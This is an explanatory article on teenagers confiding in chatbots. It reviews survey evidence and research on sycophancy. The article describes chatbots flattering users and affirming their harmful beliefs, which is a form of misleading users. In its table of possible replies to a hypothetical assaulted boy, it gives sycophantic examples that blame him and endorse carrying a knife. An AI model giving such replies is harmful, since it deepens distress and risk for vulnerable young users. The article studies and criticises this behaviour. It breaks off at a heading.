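# Young people using chatbots for emotional support, and how sycophantic replies can reinforce harmful beliefs

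## Chatbots as confidants, and the argument that their agreement does harm

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with its user in writing or speech. The best-known ones today, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text that can produce a fluent reply on almost any subject. People use them for homework, office work and looking things up, and also to talk about their troubles, which is common among teenagers. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* reports a survey of nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, in which one in four had asked a chatbot for mental health support. Among victims of serious violence, 38% had done so.

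Psychologists and public bodies worry about how chatbots reply to these teenagers. Chatbots tend to agree with and flatter users, and to reinforce their view of a situation instead of challenging it, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Congress's audit office. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy when the agreement goes beyond what the facts or the situation warrant. The further claim that chatbots make unhappy young people think worse of themselves or of others has several parts, and no single kind of study could establish them all.

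### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model calculates what is most likely to come next in a text, as CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. After each attempt, training slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model (its "weights"), and after millions of sentences its guesses become good. Several endings remain plausible, such as "right", "around" and "back", so the program chooses partly by chance and can answer the same question differently each time. Judging how a chatbot treats a frightened teenager therefore requires many replies, since a single screenshot may show an unusual one.

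The model writes a reply by predicting one word (or piece of a word), adding it to the text, and predicting the next until the reply is complete. The program sends the model the full conversation so far with every new message, which is why a chatbot seems to remember what the user wrote ten minutes ago. Maven Analytics' *How ChatGPT Works* describes the lasting "memory" that OpenAI added in 2024 as a separate layer on top of this.

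If a girl opens a conversation with "everyone in my year hates me", that sentence stays in the transcript and influences each later reply. The chatbot's own messages do too, so if its second message agreed with her, that agreement is part of the text from which it computes the tenth. The chatbot also has only her side of the story unless she supplies another, whereas a friend might know the other girls or have been in the room. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) counts an understanding of the user's history and the ability to read non-verbal cues among the qualifications for mental health care, and finds no consensus that chatbots have them.

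Learning to predict internet text does not by itself make a program polite. Developers train the model further, in a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. They may use selected examples, and they may use human feedback, rewarding the outputs that people prefer and penalising the others. Here, "preference training" means training a model to give more of the replies that people rate highly. Developers then put the model in a product with a chat window, standing instructions and perhaps a filter for dangerous content. A chatbot's warmth, readiness to agree and tendency to suggest a helpline all depend on choices made at these stages. Two products that run on the same model can behave quite differently, and the same product can change from month to month.

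### Assistants, companions and therapy chatbots

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose assistants, and emotional support is one of their many uses. They matter most for this subject because, as the clinicians Moore, Kelly and Dvir point out in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026), most teenagers use tools of this sort, which nobody designed or validated for mental health support. ChatGPT is the chatbot that American teenagers most often report using, according to a survey cited in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026).

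The makers of companion chatbots intend them to act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and to keep the relationship going. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five popular companion apps, describes how users can set a character's appearance, gender, age and life story, and even write its "thoughts". The apps also offer synthetic voices, pictures and video calls. The paper cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025. The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, which regulates such products, defines them partly by whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, rather than by how a company advertises it.

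Therapy chatbots are the rarest of the three. Clinicians or companies build them to deliver a psychological treatment and test whether it works. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial in which Heinz and colleagues gave one to adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders and compared them with people on a waiting list. Many apps that look similar are "wellness" products, whose makers offer help with stress or low mood but make no medical claims, and so avoid regulation as medical devices. According to GAO, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026.

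People use companion apps and general-purpose assistants for some of the same things. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika and interviewed 30, and found some who confided in ChatGPT and some who used Replika to help them write. Companions and assistants also increasingly share the same underlying software, so *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions by their relational purpose and the settings that serve it. The American Psychological Association, by contrast, puts Character.AI, a companion service, in the same category as ChatGPT because neither claims to treat anyone.

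The distinction still matters because evidence about one kind of chatbot does not automatically apply to another. A trial in which a therapy chatbot eased depression does not show that an assistant nobody tested for that purpose would do the same. A disturbing conversation with a role-playing character is also weak evidence of how an ordinary assistant would have answered, since the character may have stayed in its part because the user asked it to.

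### Why a distressed teenager might choose one

Moore and colleagues imagine a girl awake at two in the morning, worrying about a friend. She doesn't want to wake her parents, so she tells a chatbot that she is too stressed to sleep. It immediately replies with a sympathetic question, and twenty minutes later she is calm enough to go to bed. The example shows most of the appeal. The chatbot is available at that hour, costs little or nothing, and doesn't require her to wait for an appointment or approach an adult.

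Shame is another reason. People who avoid mental health services often do so because of stigma, mistrust, cost or a wish to sort things out alone, and using a chatbot avoids all of these barriers. The American Psychological Association adds that a chatbot may be the only outlet that feels private for some young people, particularly if home is unsafe or there is no adult they trust. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examined Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers, though nobody verified the ages. The posters described companion chatbots as sources of comfort and recognition, and as a place to rehearse relationships. The paper also draws on earlier research in which people disclosed more to a computer because they felt less exposed to judgement. It distinguishes that feeling from actual privacy, which is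 right because companies record what users type.

A young person who has been through violence, or has hurt someone else, has more to fear from telling an adult. A teacher might call home. A licensed therapist in the United States must typically report a risk of harm to the patient or others. Friends may take sides or tell other people. A chatbot can respond to a confession as calmly as to a question about algebra. The teenager may be wrong to assume that nobody else will ever see the conversation, but that assumption is enough to make the chatbot easier to confide in.

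When a friend goes quiet or a mother looks frightened, the speaker learns something about what he has just said. The qualities that make a chatbot easy to confide in can deprive him of that information.

### The argument in five premises

The case against agreement appears in compressed form in the American Psychological Association's advisory. Language models trained to be agreeable, it warns, can reinforce confirmation bias (the habit of noticing whatever fits a belief one already holds) and cognitive distortions, the clinical term for skewed patterns of thought, such as treating one rejection as proof that nobody could ever like you. A user may then end up in a cycle in which an unhealthy thought meets with approval and grows. Applied to young people and written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

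1. Many distressed young people bring their beliefs about themselves and others to chatbots.
2. Chatbots affirm those beliefs more than a person would.
3. Affirmation strengthens a belief.
4. Some of the beliefs young people bring, especially after violence, are harmful if strengthened.
5. Other people do not correct them in time.

The conclusion is that chatbots make some young people hold harmful beliefs more firmly than they otherwise would, which raises the risk of harm to them or to people around them.

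In a hypothetical case, some older boys beat up a fifteen-year-old on his way home. He comes to believe that they attacked him because he looked weak, and that he'll be safe only if he carries a knife. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, a small minority of teenagers did say that fear of violence had driven them to extreme measures such as carrying a weapon or joining a gang. One night he writes all this to a chatbot. It could take his fear seriously and still question the knife, or it could tell him that he is right and that nobody else is going to protect him. According to the argument, chatbots give the second kind of reply more often than people do. That reply makes him more certain of his belief, which makes him more likely to carry the knife, and no one finds out soon enough to talk him out of it.

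### What would support or sink each step

Large representative surveys mostly ask young people whether they use chatbots for "support" or "advice", which doesn't reveal whether they confide harmful beliefs. A boy who wanted a breathing exercise before an exam and a girl who wrote that her father's violence was her own fault would both answer yes. To learn what teenagers believe when they turn to a chatbot, researchers need to read the conversations or ask much more specific questions. If few teenagers confide such beliefs, the harm would be rare, but it could still be serious for those few.

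A fair comparison would give chatbots and people the same message and have raters judge whether each reply affirms it. The result would depend heavily on which people were chosen. The American Psychological Association contrasts the agreeable chatbot with a trained professional, who learns when to support a patient and when to challenge them. But at two in the morning, the realistic alternative is a best friend, who may well agree with everything, or nobody at all. If chatbots affirmed no more than friends do, the remaining complaint would be that chatbots are always available, unlike friends.

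The causal argument depends most on the claim that affirmation strengthens belief, which surveys can do little to test. Teenagers with fixed ideas may prefer chatbots that agree with them, which would produce the same correlation even if affirmation had no effect. Testing the claim requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to an affirming reply or a neutral one, which offers several perspectives without taking a side, and measures the belief before and after. The experiment should also run long enough to show whether any change lasts. Greene-Sanders (2026), in a report for the US Congress, observes that much of what is known about chatbots and mental health comes from short-term studies or from the companies' own disclosures. Researchers cannot ethically have a chatbot tell a frightened fourteen-year-old that he is right to want revenge, so evidence on the gravest beliefs has to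 come indirectly from experiments on milder beliefs, usually with adults, and from records of cases that went wrong. If affirmation turned out not to strengthen belief, chatbots might still be too agreeable and the beliefs still dangerous, but critics could then say only that a chatbot had missed a chance to question the belief.

Researchers can learn which beliefs are harmful without studying chatbots, by following young people over time and recording which convictions come before self-harm, retaliation or carrying a weapon. They also need to sort the beliefs carefully, because a high rate of chatbot agreement does not by itself measure harm. A girl who writes that the assault was not her fault is right, and agreement may do her good. A boy who writes that his stepfather is dangerous may be describing the facts.

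Whether anyone else steps in to challenge a harmful belief is the hardest thing to observe. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked young Americans who had sought mental health advice from chatbots whether they had told anyone about it, and most had not. This suggests that others may not get the chance to step in, but a teenager can keep quiet about the chatbot and still tell her sister what she believes. Only a study that tracks both the belief and who hears about it could show how often others step in. If a parent or friend notices the belief early, a chatbot's agreement may only delay its correction.

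A weak premise makes the conclusion less likely, or limits it to fewer people, but does not weaken the other four premises. Even if all five are well supported, the conclusion can still fail if they hold for different people. For example, adults in an experiment may become surer of themselves after a quarrel with a colleague, and many teenagers may use chatbots. But chatbots may agree far less when users talk about knives or suicide than when they talk about quarrels, because developers train them to. It is also possible that the premises all hold for the same group. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey in which the heaviest users included young people who had suffered bullying or violence at home. If the premises do overlap in this way, an effect that looks slight across all teenagers could be large among those with the most dangerous beliefs and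 the fewest people to tell.

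## How many young people use chatbots for support, and how many of them are victims of violence

In one 2025 survey, a quarter of teenagers in England and Wales had used a chatbot for advice or support. In another from the same year, 2.7% of school students in England had used one for their mental health. Both surveys had more than 10,000 respondents, so chance cannot explain the difference. The argument's first premise, that many distressed young people bring their beliefs to chatbots, is much easier to defend if the first result is right.

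### The two surveys

The higher figure comes from the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to keep children out of violence. Its polling company, Savanta, collected 10,835 responses from 13- to 17-year-olds through commercial online panels between 16 May and 2 July 2025. According to the charity's *Children, violence and vulnerability 2025* (2025), Savanta reached everyone under 16 through a parent, who agreed to the survey and handed over the device. It aimed to recruit half of the 16- and 17-year-olds directly. Teenagers were told to answer alone, somewhere private, and the charity weighted the results to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class.

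The Youth Endowment Fund presents the 25% as use for mental health support in the past year, but its survey question was broader. The Fund asked respondents whether they had used any "online or digital sources of advice or support", and the six named options were health websites, forums, mental health apps, paid online therapists, AI chatbots and helplines. The question set no time limit, and neither it nor the chatbot option included the words "mental health". Because it came at the end of a block about mental health, most respondents probably assumed it meant support of that kind, but someone who had only asked ChatGPT how to revise for chemistry could truthfully have ticked the box.

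The lower figure comes from the OxWell Student Survey, which researchers at the University of Oxford run in English schools. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 24,132 students, most of them aged 11 to 18. The students filled in the survey during the school day between February and May 2025, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. They marked which sources of mental health support they had used in the past year, from a list ranging from information websites to specialist services. A total of 662 students chose "AI/LLM platforms (e.g. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot)", where LLM stands for large language model.

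### What could explain a ninefold gap

Timing explains very little of the difference between the two British surveys, which were at most a few months apart. In the United States, the share of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose by about half between early spring and November 2025. Three months of growth at that rate would raise 2.7% to only about 3.1%.

Age explains more of the difference, though still not much. The OxWell students averaged 14.0 years old, about a year younger than the Youth Endowment Fund's sample, and more than half were in the first stage of secondary school, which ends at about 14. Older teenagers use chatbots for support more often. But even if all 662 users had come from the older 44% of students, the rate in that group would have been 6.2%, a quarter of the higher figure.

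Missing answers cannot explain the gap either. About a quarter of the students who agreed to take part in OxWell never reached the chatbot question, and more than nine in ten of them would have to be users for the true rate to be 25%.

Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that the framing of their question lowered their figure. Many other surveys ask what people use AI for, with mental health as one use among several, while OxWell asked students where they had found mental health support. This is a good explanation for the gap between OxWell and the American surveys, but it fits the Youth Endowment Fund's survey less well, since its question also started from sources of support.

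Several smaller differences in wording would also tend to make OxWell's figure lower than the Youth Endowment Fund's. OxWell specified mental health and the past year, while the Youth Endowment Fund specified neither. OxWell listed chatbots alongside both human and digital sources of help, and a student who thinks of her mother as her support may not think of ChatGPT. A twelve-year-old may not know what OxWell's term "AI/LLM platform" means. OxWell's three examples were all general-purpose assistants, whereas the Youth Endowment Fund also named Character.AI, so a girl who confides in a fictional character might have ticked the box in the Youth Endowment Fund's survey but not in OxWell's.

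Students may also have been less willing to report something embarrassing at a classroom computer, with a classmate at the next desk, than they would have been in private. However, the same students answered questions about self-harm in the same classrooms.

Neither survey drew a random sample. Local authorities and school groups invited schools to join OxWell, and the schools that accepted may differ from the rest. The Youth Endowment Fund relied on families who sign up to answer online questionnaires, and these families may be more comfortable with technology than others. Online panels also attract careless respondents. Savanta removed 4,109 responses, including 2,531 from people who kept choosing the same extreme answer, but some careless responses probably remained. When people tick answers at random, rare answers tend to look more common than they are.

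Researchers could test some of these explanations with existing data. They could restrict OxWell to ages 13 to 17, and compare the Youth Endowment Fund's respondents in the South East, which includes Oxfordshire, and the North West, which includes Liverpool, with those elsewhere. Testing the effects of wording and setting would require an experiment in which half the respondents to one survey get each version of the question, or half answer it in each setting. A 2026 edition of the Youth Endowment Fund survey, covering nearly 10,000 teenagers, is being published in four parts. The second, *Violence and social media* (2026), covers what teenagers see and post online rather than where they look for help. Repeating the chatbot question in the same words would measure growth, but the question would still be ambiguous.

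### The American surveys

In the United States, two surveys led by researchers at the research institute RAND asked a more concrete question. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025, and 13.1% said they had ever sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. In November 2025, McBain and colleagues added stress to the list of feelings and surveyed 1,009 people in the same age range, and 19.2% said they had. Both surveys used panels recruited from random samples of American households, so they provide a stronger basis for a national estimate than either British survey.

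The 19.2% includes young adults aged 18 to 21, who use chatbots more (24.1%), which implies about 16% for those aged 12 to 17. The same calculation on the first survey gives about 8% for the under-18s. Use among minors seems to have roughly doubled in less than a year, while use among young adults barely changed. The estimate is rough, because the first survey included only 147 young adults and the second had a smaller share of the youngest children. The word "stressed" in the second survey's question may also have led some people to answer yes who would have said no to the earlier question.

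The share of all respondents who sought such advice at least monthly barely changed, from 8.6% in the first survey to 8.2% in the second. As a share of users, it fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. The growth was therefore in young people who had tried it once or did it occasionally. The share who have ever sought such advice also tends to rise over time, since anyone who has done it once will always count. For the argument about harmful beliefs, the stable 8% may matter more than the growing 19%, because a person who returns every month gives a chatbot many more chances to agree.

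The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) presents a third American survey, conducted by Surgo Health and nationally representative of young people. Among those who reported mental health struggles, 12% used generative AI for mental health support. This is below the 19.2% for young people in general, which is surprising because those who are struggling would presumably use it more. The most likely reason is again the wording. A girl who asks a chatbot how to calm down before an exam has sought advice while nervous, but she may not call that mental health support. If wording has this effect in the United States, it probably explains much of the British gap too.

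The share of young people who use chatbots at all sets an upper limit on the share who use them for support. McBain and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. Together with the estimate of 16% for minors, this suggests that about one in four teenage chatbot users has asked for help with a painful feeling. In a March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had tried a chatbot, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026). Chatterjee's summary for the broadcaster NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), reports that nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had done so, and nearly three-quarters by the age of 13. It also says that most children use chatbots for homework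 and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious, but it gives no separate rate for emotional support.

| Survey | Respondents and dates | What the question covered | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Endowment Fund | 10,835 aged 13–17, England and Wales, May–July 2025 | Online or digital advice or support, no time limit | 25% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students, mostly aged 11–18, England, February–May 2025 | Mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
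| McBain and colleagues, first survey | 1,058 aged 12–21, US, February–March 2025 | Ever sought advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, second survey | 1,009 aged 12–21, US, November 2025 | Ever sought advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| The Jed Foundation, with Surgo Health | Nationally representative sample of young people, US, published February 2026 | Mental health support, among those reporting struggles | 12% |

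These figures measure different things. Perhaps one teenager in six has asked a chatbot for help with a bad feeling, but far fewer think of chatbots as a source of mental health care. The lower number may not be the relevant one here, because it can leave out users whose beliefs a chatbot might confirm, such as a boy who writes to ChatGPT because he is furious with his stepfather but would never say he had a mental health problem.

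### How many users are victims of violence

Only the Youth Endowment Fund's survey measured both chatbot use and serious violence in a large sample. It counted violence as serious if the victim needed treatment from a doctor or at a hospital. Of the teenagers who had suffered such violence in the past year, 38% had used a chatbot for support, compared with 44% of those who had committed it and 23% of those not involved in violence.

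Victims of serious violence make up about 8% of the teenagers who use chatbots for support. The Youth Endowment Fund's *The scale of violence affecting children* (2025) reports that 5.2% of teenagers had been victims of serious violence in the past year and 3.3% had committed it. In a group of 1,000 teenagers, about 250 would have used a chatbot for support. The group would include 52 victims, about 20 of whom would be among those users.

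About 6% of users were perpetrators, and roughly one in ten had been a victim, a perpetrator or both. Of those who had committed serious violence, 58% had also suffered it. This overlap makes it hard to treat victims and perpetrators as separate groups with different needs. Among teenagers who had carried a weapon in the past year, 79% had been victims of some form of violence.

The share is much larger if milder violence is included. Eighteen per cent of teenagers had been victims of some violence and 13% had committed some, and about 24% had done either or both. Chatbot use was 25% among all teenagers and 23% among those not involved in violence, so about 31% of those involved must have used one. They would therefore make up around three in ten users. This estimate is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

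The true number of serious victims is probably higher. A teenager who told nobody about a sexual assault would not have seen a doctor, so the survey would not count the assault as serious. Parents also controlled access to the survey for everyone under 16, and a parent who hits a child has an obvious reason to refuse. The estimates for the serious groups rest on only about 560 victims and 360 perpetrators, so their margins of error are four or five percentage points. These samples are large enough to show that more than 23% of each group use chatbots, but too small to be confident that perpetrators use them more than victims do.

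The English school survey measured bullying rather than serious violence, and Okechukwu and colleagues found a weaker and less regular pattern. They used odds ratios, which compare the odds of chatbot use in two groups after allowing for other differences; a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.42 for students who had been bullied a few times in recent months and 1.57 for those bullied two or three times a month. Students bullied more often showed no clear increase. If bullying by itself drove students to chatbots, the most frequent victims should show the clearest increase, but that group may have been small.

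Other differences were larger. The odds of use were more than three times as high among Asian students as among white students, and more than twice as high among trans and gender-diverse students. Students who often went without enough food, often felt lonely or had ever harmed themselves were also more likely to use chatbots. The rate of use across all teenagers is uncertain, but in both surveys young people in difficulty were overrepresented among users.

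### Most users approve, and most tell nobody

Among the Americans who had sought advice from a chatbot, 92.7% in the first survey and 91.7% in the second called it at least somewhat helpful. Among the English students who had used one for support, only 55.9% called it helpful, while 31.4% said it was neither helpful nor unhelpful and 12.8% said it was unhelpful. Much of this difference comes from the choice of answers. The English students could choose a neutral answer, while the Americans could choose only "very helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", so those with a lukewarm opinion had to call the advice helpful or not helpful. In the second American survey, two-thirds of users chose "somewhat helpful" and only a quarter chose "very helpful".

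Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper, reported that 55.5% of young people in OxWell data who had used the NHS's specialist mental health services for children found them helpful, which is almost the same as the rating for chatbots. But those services treat the most serious cases, which are the hardest to help, so similar ratings do not mean that the two are equally good.

Satisfaction ratings are also a poor guide to whether chatbots help or harm young people. McBain and colleagues point out that users may rate chatbots as helpful because the chatbots flatter them. Suppose a boy asks whether his friends are deliberately leaving him out, and a chatbot agrees that they are. He may feel understood and tick "very helpful", even if his friends had just forgotten to message him. High ratings are to be expected whether chatbots give good advice or agree with users in harmful ways.

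Of the English students who had used AI for support, 63.2% said they would have liked additional mental health support of some kind. Students who had harmed themselves had about twice the odds of saying so. Among the users, 92.1% had other help as well, and 46.1% had used formal health or social care, so many wanted more support even though they already had help besides a chatbot. Only 52 students in the whole sample had relied on AI alone.

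In the second American survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody that they asked chatbots for mental health advice, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These percentages are based on fewer than 200 users. McBain and colleagues knew of no comparable figure for how many young people hide ordinary counselling from their parents, so it is hard to say how unusual it is to tell nobody about chatbot use. Some teenagers may not mention a chatbot because they see it as no more important than a search engine.

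Even people who have a therapist may not tell them that they use chatbots for support. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* describes a survey of first-year applied psychology students, 73 of whom had used chatbots for mental health purposes. Of the 42 who were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist. But half of the 42 had finished treatment, and some of them may have started using chatbots only afterwards. The sample is also small and limited to psychology students, so it doesn't show how common this is among young people in general.

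If a teenager's parent and therapist don't know she uses a chatbot, then even when she tells them what she believes, the parent can't ask what the chatbot replied, and the therapist can't tell why she has become more certain since last week.

### Reasons for turning to a chatbot, and the treatment gap

The big surveys offer little evidence on why teenagers use chatbots for support. The Youth Endowment Fund and McBain and colleagues both suggest that speed and privacy are attractions, but neither asked users for their reasons. Mental Health UK did ask in *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, but its respondents were adults. Among those who had used chatbots in this way, 41% cited ease of access, 24% long waits for mental health care and 24% discomfort about discussing mental health with friends or family.

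Long waits are common among teenagers. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, a quarter of respondents had been diagnosed with a mental health condition or a neurodevelopmental condition such as autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and another 21% suspected they had one. Among those with a diagnosis, only 37% were receiving treatment or support, and 53% were receiving no professional help. Among those who suspected a condition, the figures were 18% and 71%. The rest gave no clear answer.

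The Youth Endowment Fund's *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025) reports that 51% of the diagnosed teenagers who were going without help were on a waiting list, 13% had a referral that the service declined, and the other 36% were not waiting for help. Some may not have wanted treatment, and a teenager with mild autism may need none, so a shortage of services does not explain every case. The few teenagers who had told nobody about a condition most often said they did not think the problem was serious enough.

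Among teenagers with a diagnosed or suspected condition, 32% of those who had committed violence were receiving treatment, compared with 23% of those with no involvement in violence. They were also more likely to be on a waiting list (half, compared with 22%). Teenagers on a waiting list have usually told someone that they need help, and may then wait months for it with a chatbot available on their phone.

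In the second American survey, 27.7% of those who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months had used a chatbot, compared with 19.2% overall. Nearly half of the English users had also been in contact with formal services. The treatment gap surely pushes some teenagers towards chatbots, but if chatbots mainly served people who can't get care, users should have had less contact with doctors than other young people. A simpler explanation is that unhappy people look for help in several places at once, and a chatbot is one of the easiest to try.

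### Why the link with violence does not establish a cause

The gap between 38% and 23% cannot show that violence leads teenagers to use chatbots, partly because the Youth Endowment Fund's data don't establish which came first. Its questions on violence covered the past 12 months, while the chatbot question covered any time. A girl who asked ChatGPT for advice at 13 and was attacked at 15 would therefore be counted as a victim who had used a chatbot.

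Teenagers who had committed serious violence used online help of every kind more, not only chatbots. Among them, 92% had used some online source of support, compared with 48% of those with no involvement in violence. The ratio is 1.9, the same as for chatbots alone (44% to 23%). These teenagers are also heavy users of the internet in other ways. In the 2026 edition, 51% of those who had committed serious violence had created and shared violent content made with AI, compared with 5.4% of all teenagers. Familiarity with AI could explain part of their readiness to ask it for advice.

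Poor mental health may also help explain the link between violence and chatbot use. Of teenagers who had committed serious violence, 64% had high or very high levels of difficulty on a standard questionnaire, compared with 20% of those with no experience of violence. Distress may lead teenagers both to fight and to use chatbots, or violence may cause distress that then leads them to chatbots. But distress does not seem to explain the whole link. Among all teenagers with the highest levels of difficulty, 67% had used some online support, well below the roughly nine in ten among those affected by serious violence. The Youth Endowment Fund could use its existing data to compare chatbot use among victims and non-victims with similar difficulty scores.

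Some of the difference may also come from teenagers who answered as a joke. A respondent who ticked every box would count as both a perpetrator of serious violence and a user of every kind of support. The groups reporting serious violence are small, so a few such respondents can noticeably change the rates. If 50 of the roughly 360 perpetrators had done this, the rate of chatbot use among the rest would be about 35% instead of 44%. That is still well above 23%, so joke answers could exaggerate the link, but only a large number of them could account for all of it.

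The same caution applies to the claim that chatbots worsen mental health. In the English school survey, the odds of use were 46% higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in symptoms of depression and anxiety. We would expect this if chatbots made students more depressed, but also if depressed students turned to chatbots for help. Okechukwu and colleagues adjusted for loneliness, bullying, hunger and other factors, but this can't show whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first, because students answered every question in one sitting.

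The argument's first premise requires only that teenagers with dangerous beliefs talk to chatbots, for whatever reason. The causal question matters more for prevention. If violence drives chatbot use, quick support after an assault might reduce that use, but if both stem from long-standing depression, help would have to begin earlier. OxWell and the Youth Endowment Fund run new surveys each time instead of following the same teenagers, so repeating them would not show whether a given teenager started talking to chatbots before or after experiencing violence.

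## The difference between comforting someone and agreeing with them

A chatbot can calm an unhappy user without telling them they are right. The argument that sycophantic replies reinforce harmful beliefs depends on how often chatbots wrongly tell users they are right, and researchers disagree about which replies count as doing so.

### From false facts to flattered users

Early research on sycophancy tested whether a model would give up a correct answer to please the user. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a definition of sycophancy that has become popular among researchers is the tendency to give replies that match the user's beliefs instead of truthful ones. If someone writes that Nice is the capital of France and the model agrees, a researcher can look up the capital and confirm the error.

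No one can fact-check most of what a distressed teenager writes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In one example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". A test for agreement with stated beliefs would not flag this reply as sycophantic, because it contradicts what the user said. Yet it is probably what the user hoped to hear, and the model gave it without knowing what the user had done.

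*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of sycophancy on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A reply can protect face by praising the user or avoiding anything that would challenge them. The paper's benchmark, also called ELEPHANT, measures four behaviours: validating the user's emotions and perspective, offering vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, accepting doubtful premises, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. Good friends also validate emotions, so this list is harder to apply than the test about Nice.

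### What sycophancy is not

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if three conditions hold. First, the user has expressed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, openly or by implication. Second, the reply shifts towards what the user expressed. Third, that shift makes the reply less faithful to the evidence. This can happen without a false statement, for example when the reply drops a caveat or accepts a premise without examining it.

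Several kinds of supportive reply are not sycophantic. A chatbot can say "Thank you for telling me" or use a gentle tone without implying that the user is right. Emotional validation ("of course you're scared") acknowledges that a feeling is real and understandable. Encouragement gives someone credit for something they have done, such as asking for help, but becomes flattery when the praise is more than they earned. Agreement can also be correct, as when a boy writes that nobody had the right to hit him.

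Three people applied the conditions to 48 test items. Their agreement on the final label was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed least (0.46) on whether the user had expressed a belief. That is a weakness for this subject, because a frightened teenager may hint at what he believes instead of stating it.

The word "validation" can blur the difference between comfort and agreement because it covers much more than feelings. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) defines it as recognising and acknowledging another person's emotions, thoughts and actions. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) counts "That makes sense" as an example. If a boy has just written that he is terrified and wants a knife, "that makes sense" could refer to his terror or to his wish for a knife. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) similarly points out that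 a model can endorse a user's interpretation of events in the same warm language it would use to comfort them.

### One boy, three beliefs

The fifteen-year-old whom some older boys beat up on his way home now tells a chatbot that the attack was his own fault, that all his friends are against him, and that he should carry a knife. The table gives four possible replies to each belief.

| Kind of reply | "It was my own fault" | "All my friends are against me" | "I should carry a knife" |
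|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | "You're probably right. If you'd looked tougher, they'd have left you alone." | "They've shown you who they really are. You're better off without them." | "You have every right to protect yourself, because nobody else will." |
| Neutral | "Some people would say you could have avoided it, and others would blame the boys." | "They may have turned on you, or they may not know what to say." | "Some people feel safer with a knife, and others think it adds to the danger." |
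| Challenging | "That's wrong. They chose to hit you." | "All of them? You may be reading too much into this." | "Don't. It could get you killed or arrested." |
| Validating without agreeing | "Many people blame themselves after an attack, and it's a horrible feeling. But they chose to hit you, and that's on them." | "It's lonely to feel that nobody is on your side, especially now. What have they said or done?" | "Anyone would be scared to walk home after that. Please don't carry a knife, because you could end up hurt much worse. Who could go with you tomorrow?" |

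The self-blame is unusual because agreeing with it makes him feel worse. The sycophantic reply in the table puts his belief ahead of the truth, even though it doesn't flatter him. A chatbot could also make the opposite mistake and tell him he handled everything perfectly. That would be social sycophancy of the "You did what's right for you" kind, since the chatbot has no information about how he handled it. The accurate reply also contradicts his self-blame, but it claims only that the boys who hit him are responsible for hitting him.

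A neutral reply suits his belief about his friends, because the chatbot can't know what they think. It is a poor response to the other two beliefs, because it treats his guilt as an open question and makes carrying a knife sound like a personal preference. He might even take it as permission. Cheng, Lee and colleagues left a neutral condition out of their experiments with adults because they had found that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

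The challenging and validating replies give the same answer about the knife, but the validating reply also addresses his fear of walking home, which is why he wanted one. It leaves open his belief about the friends and asks for facts. Even careful comfort can be misread. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for users' well-being, cites relatives of people with delusions who saw them treat ordinary supportive phrases as part of the evidence that the chatbot believed them too. The validating reply therefore has to make the disagreement about the knife explicit.

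### How the definitions classify the same reply

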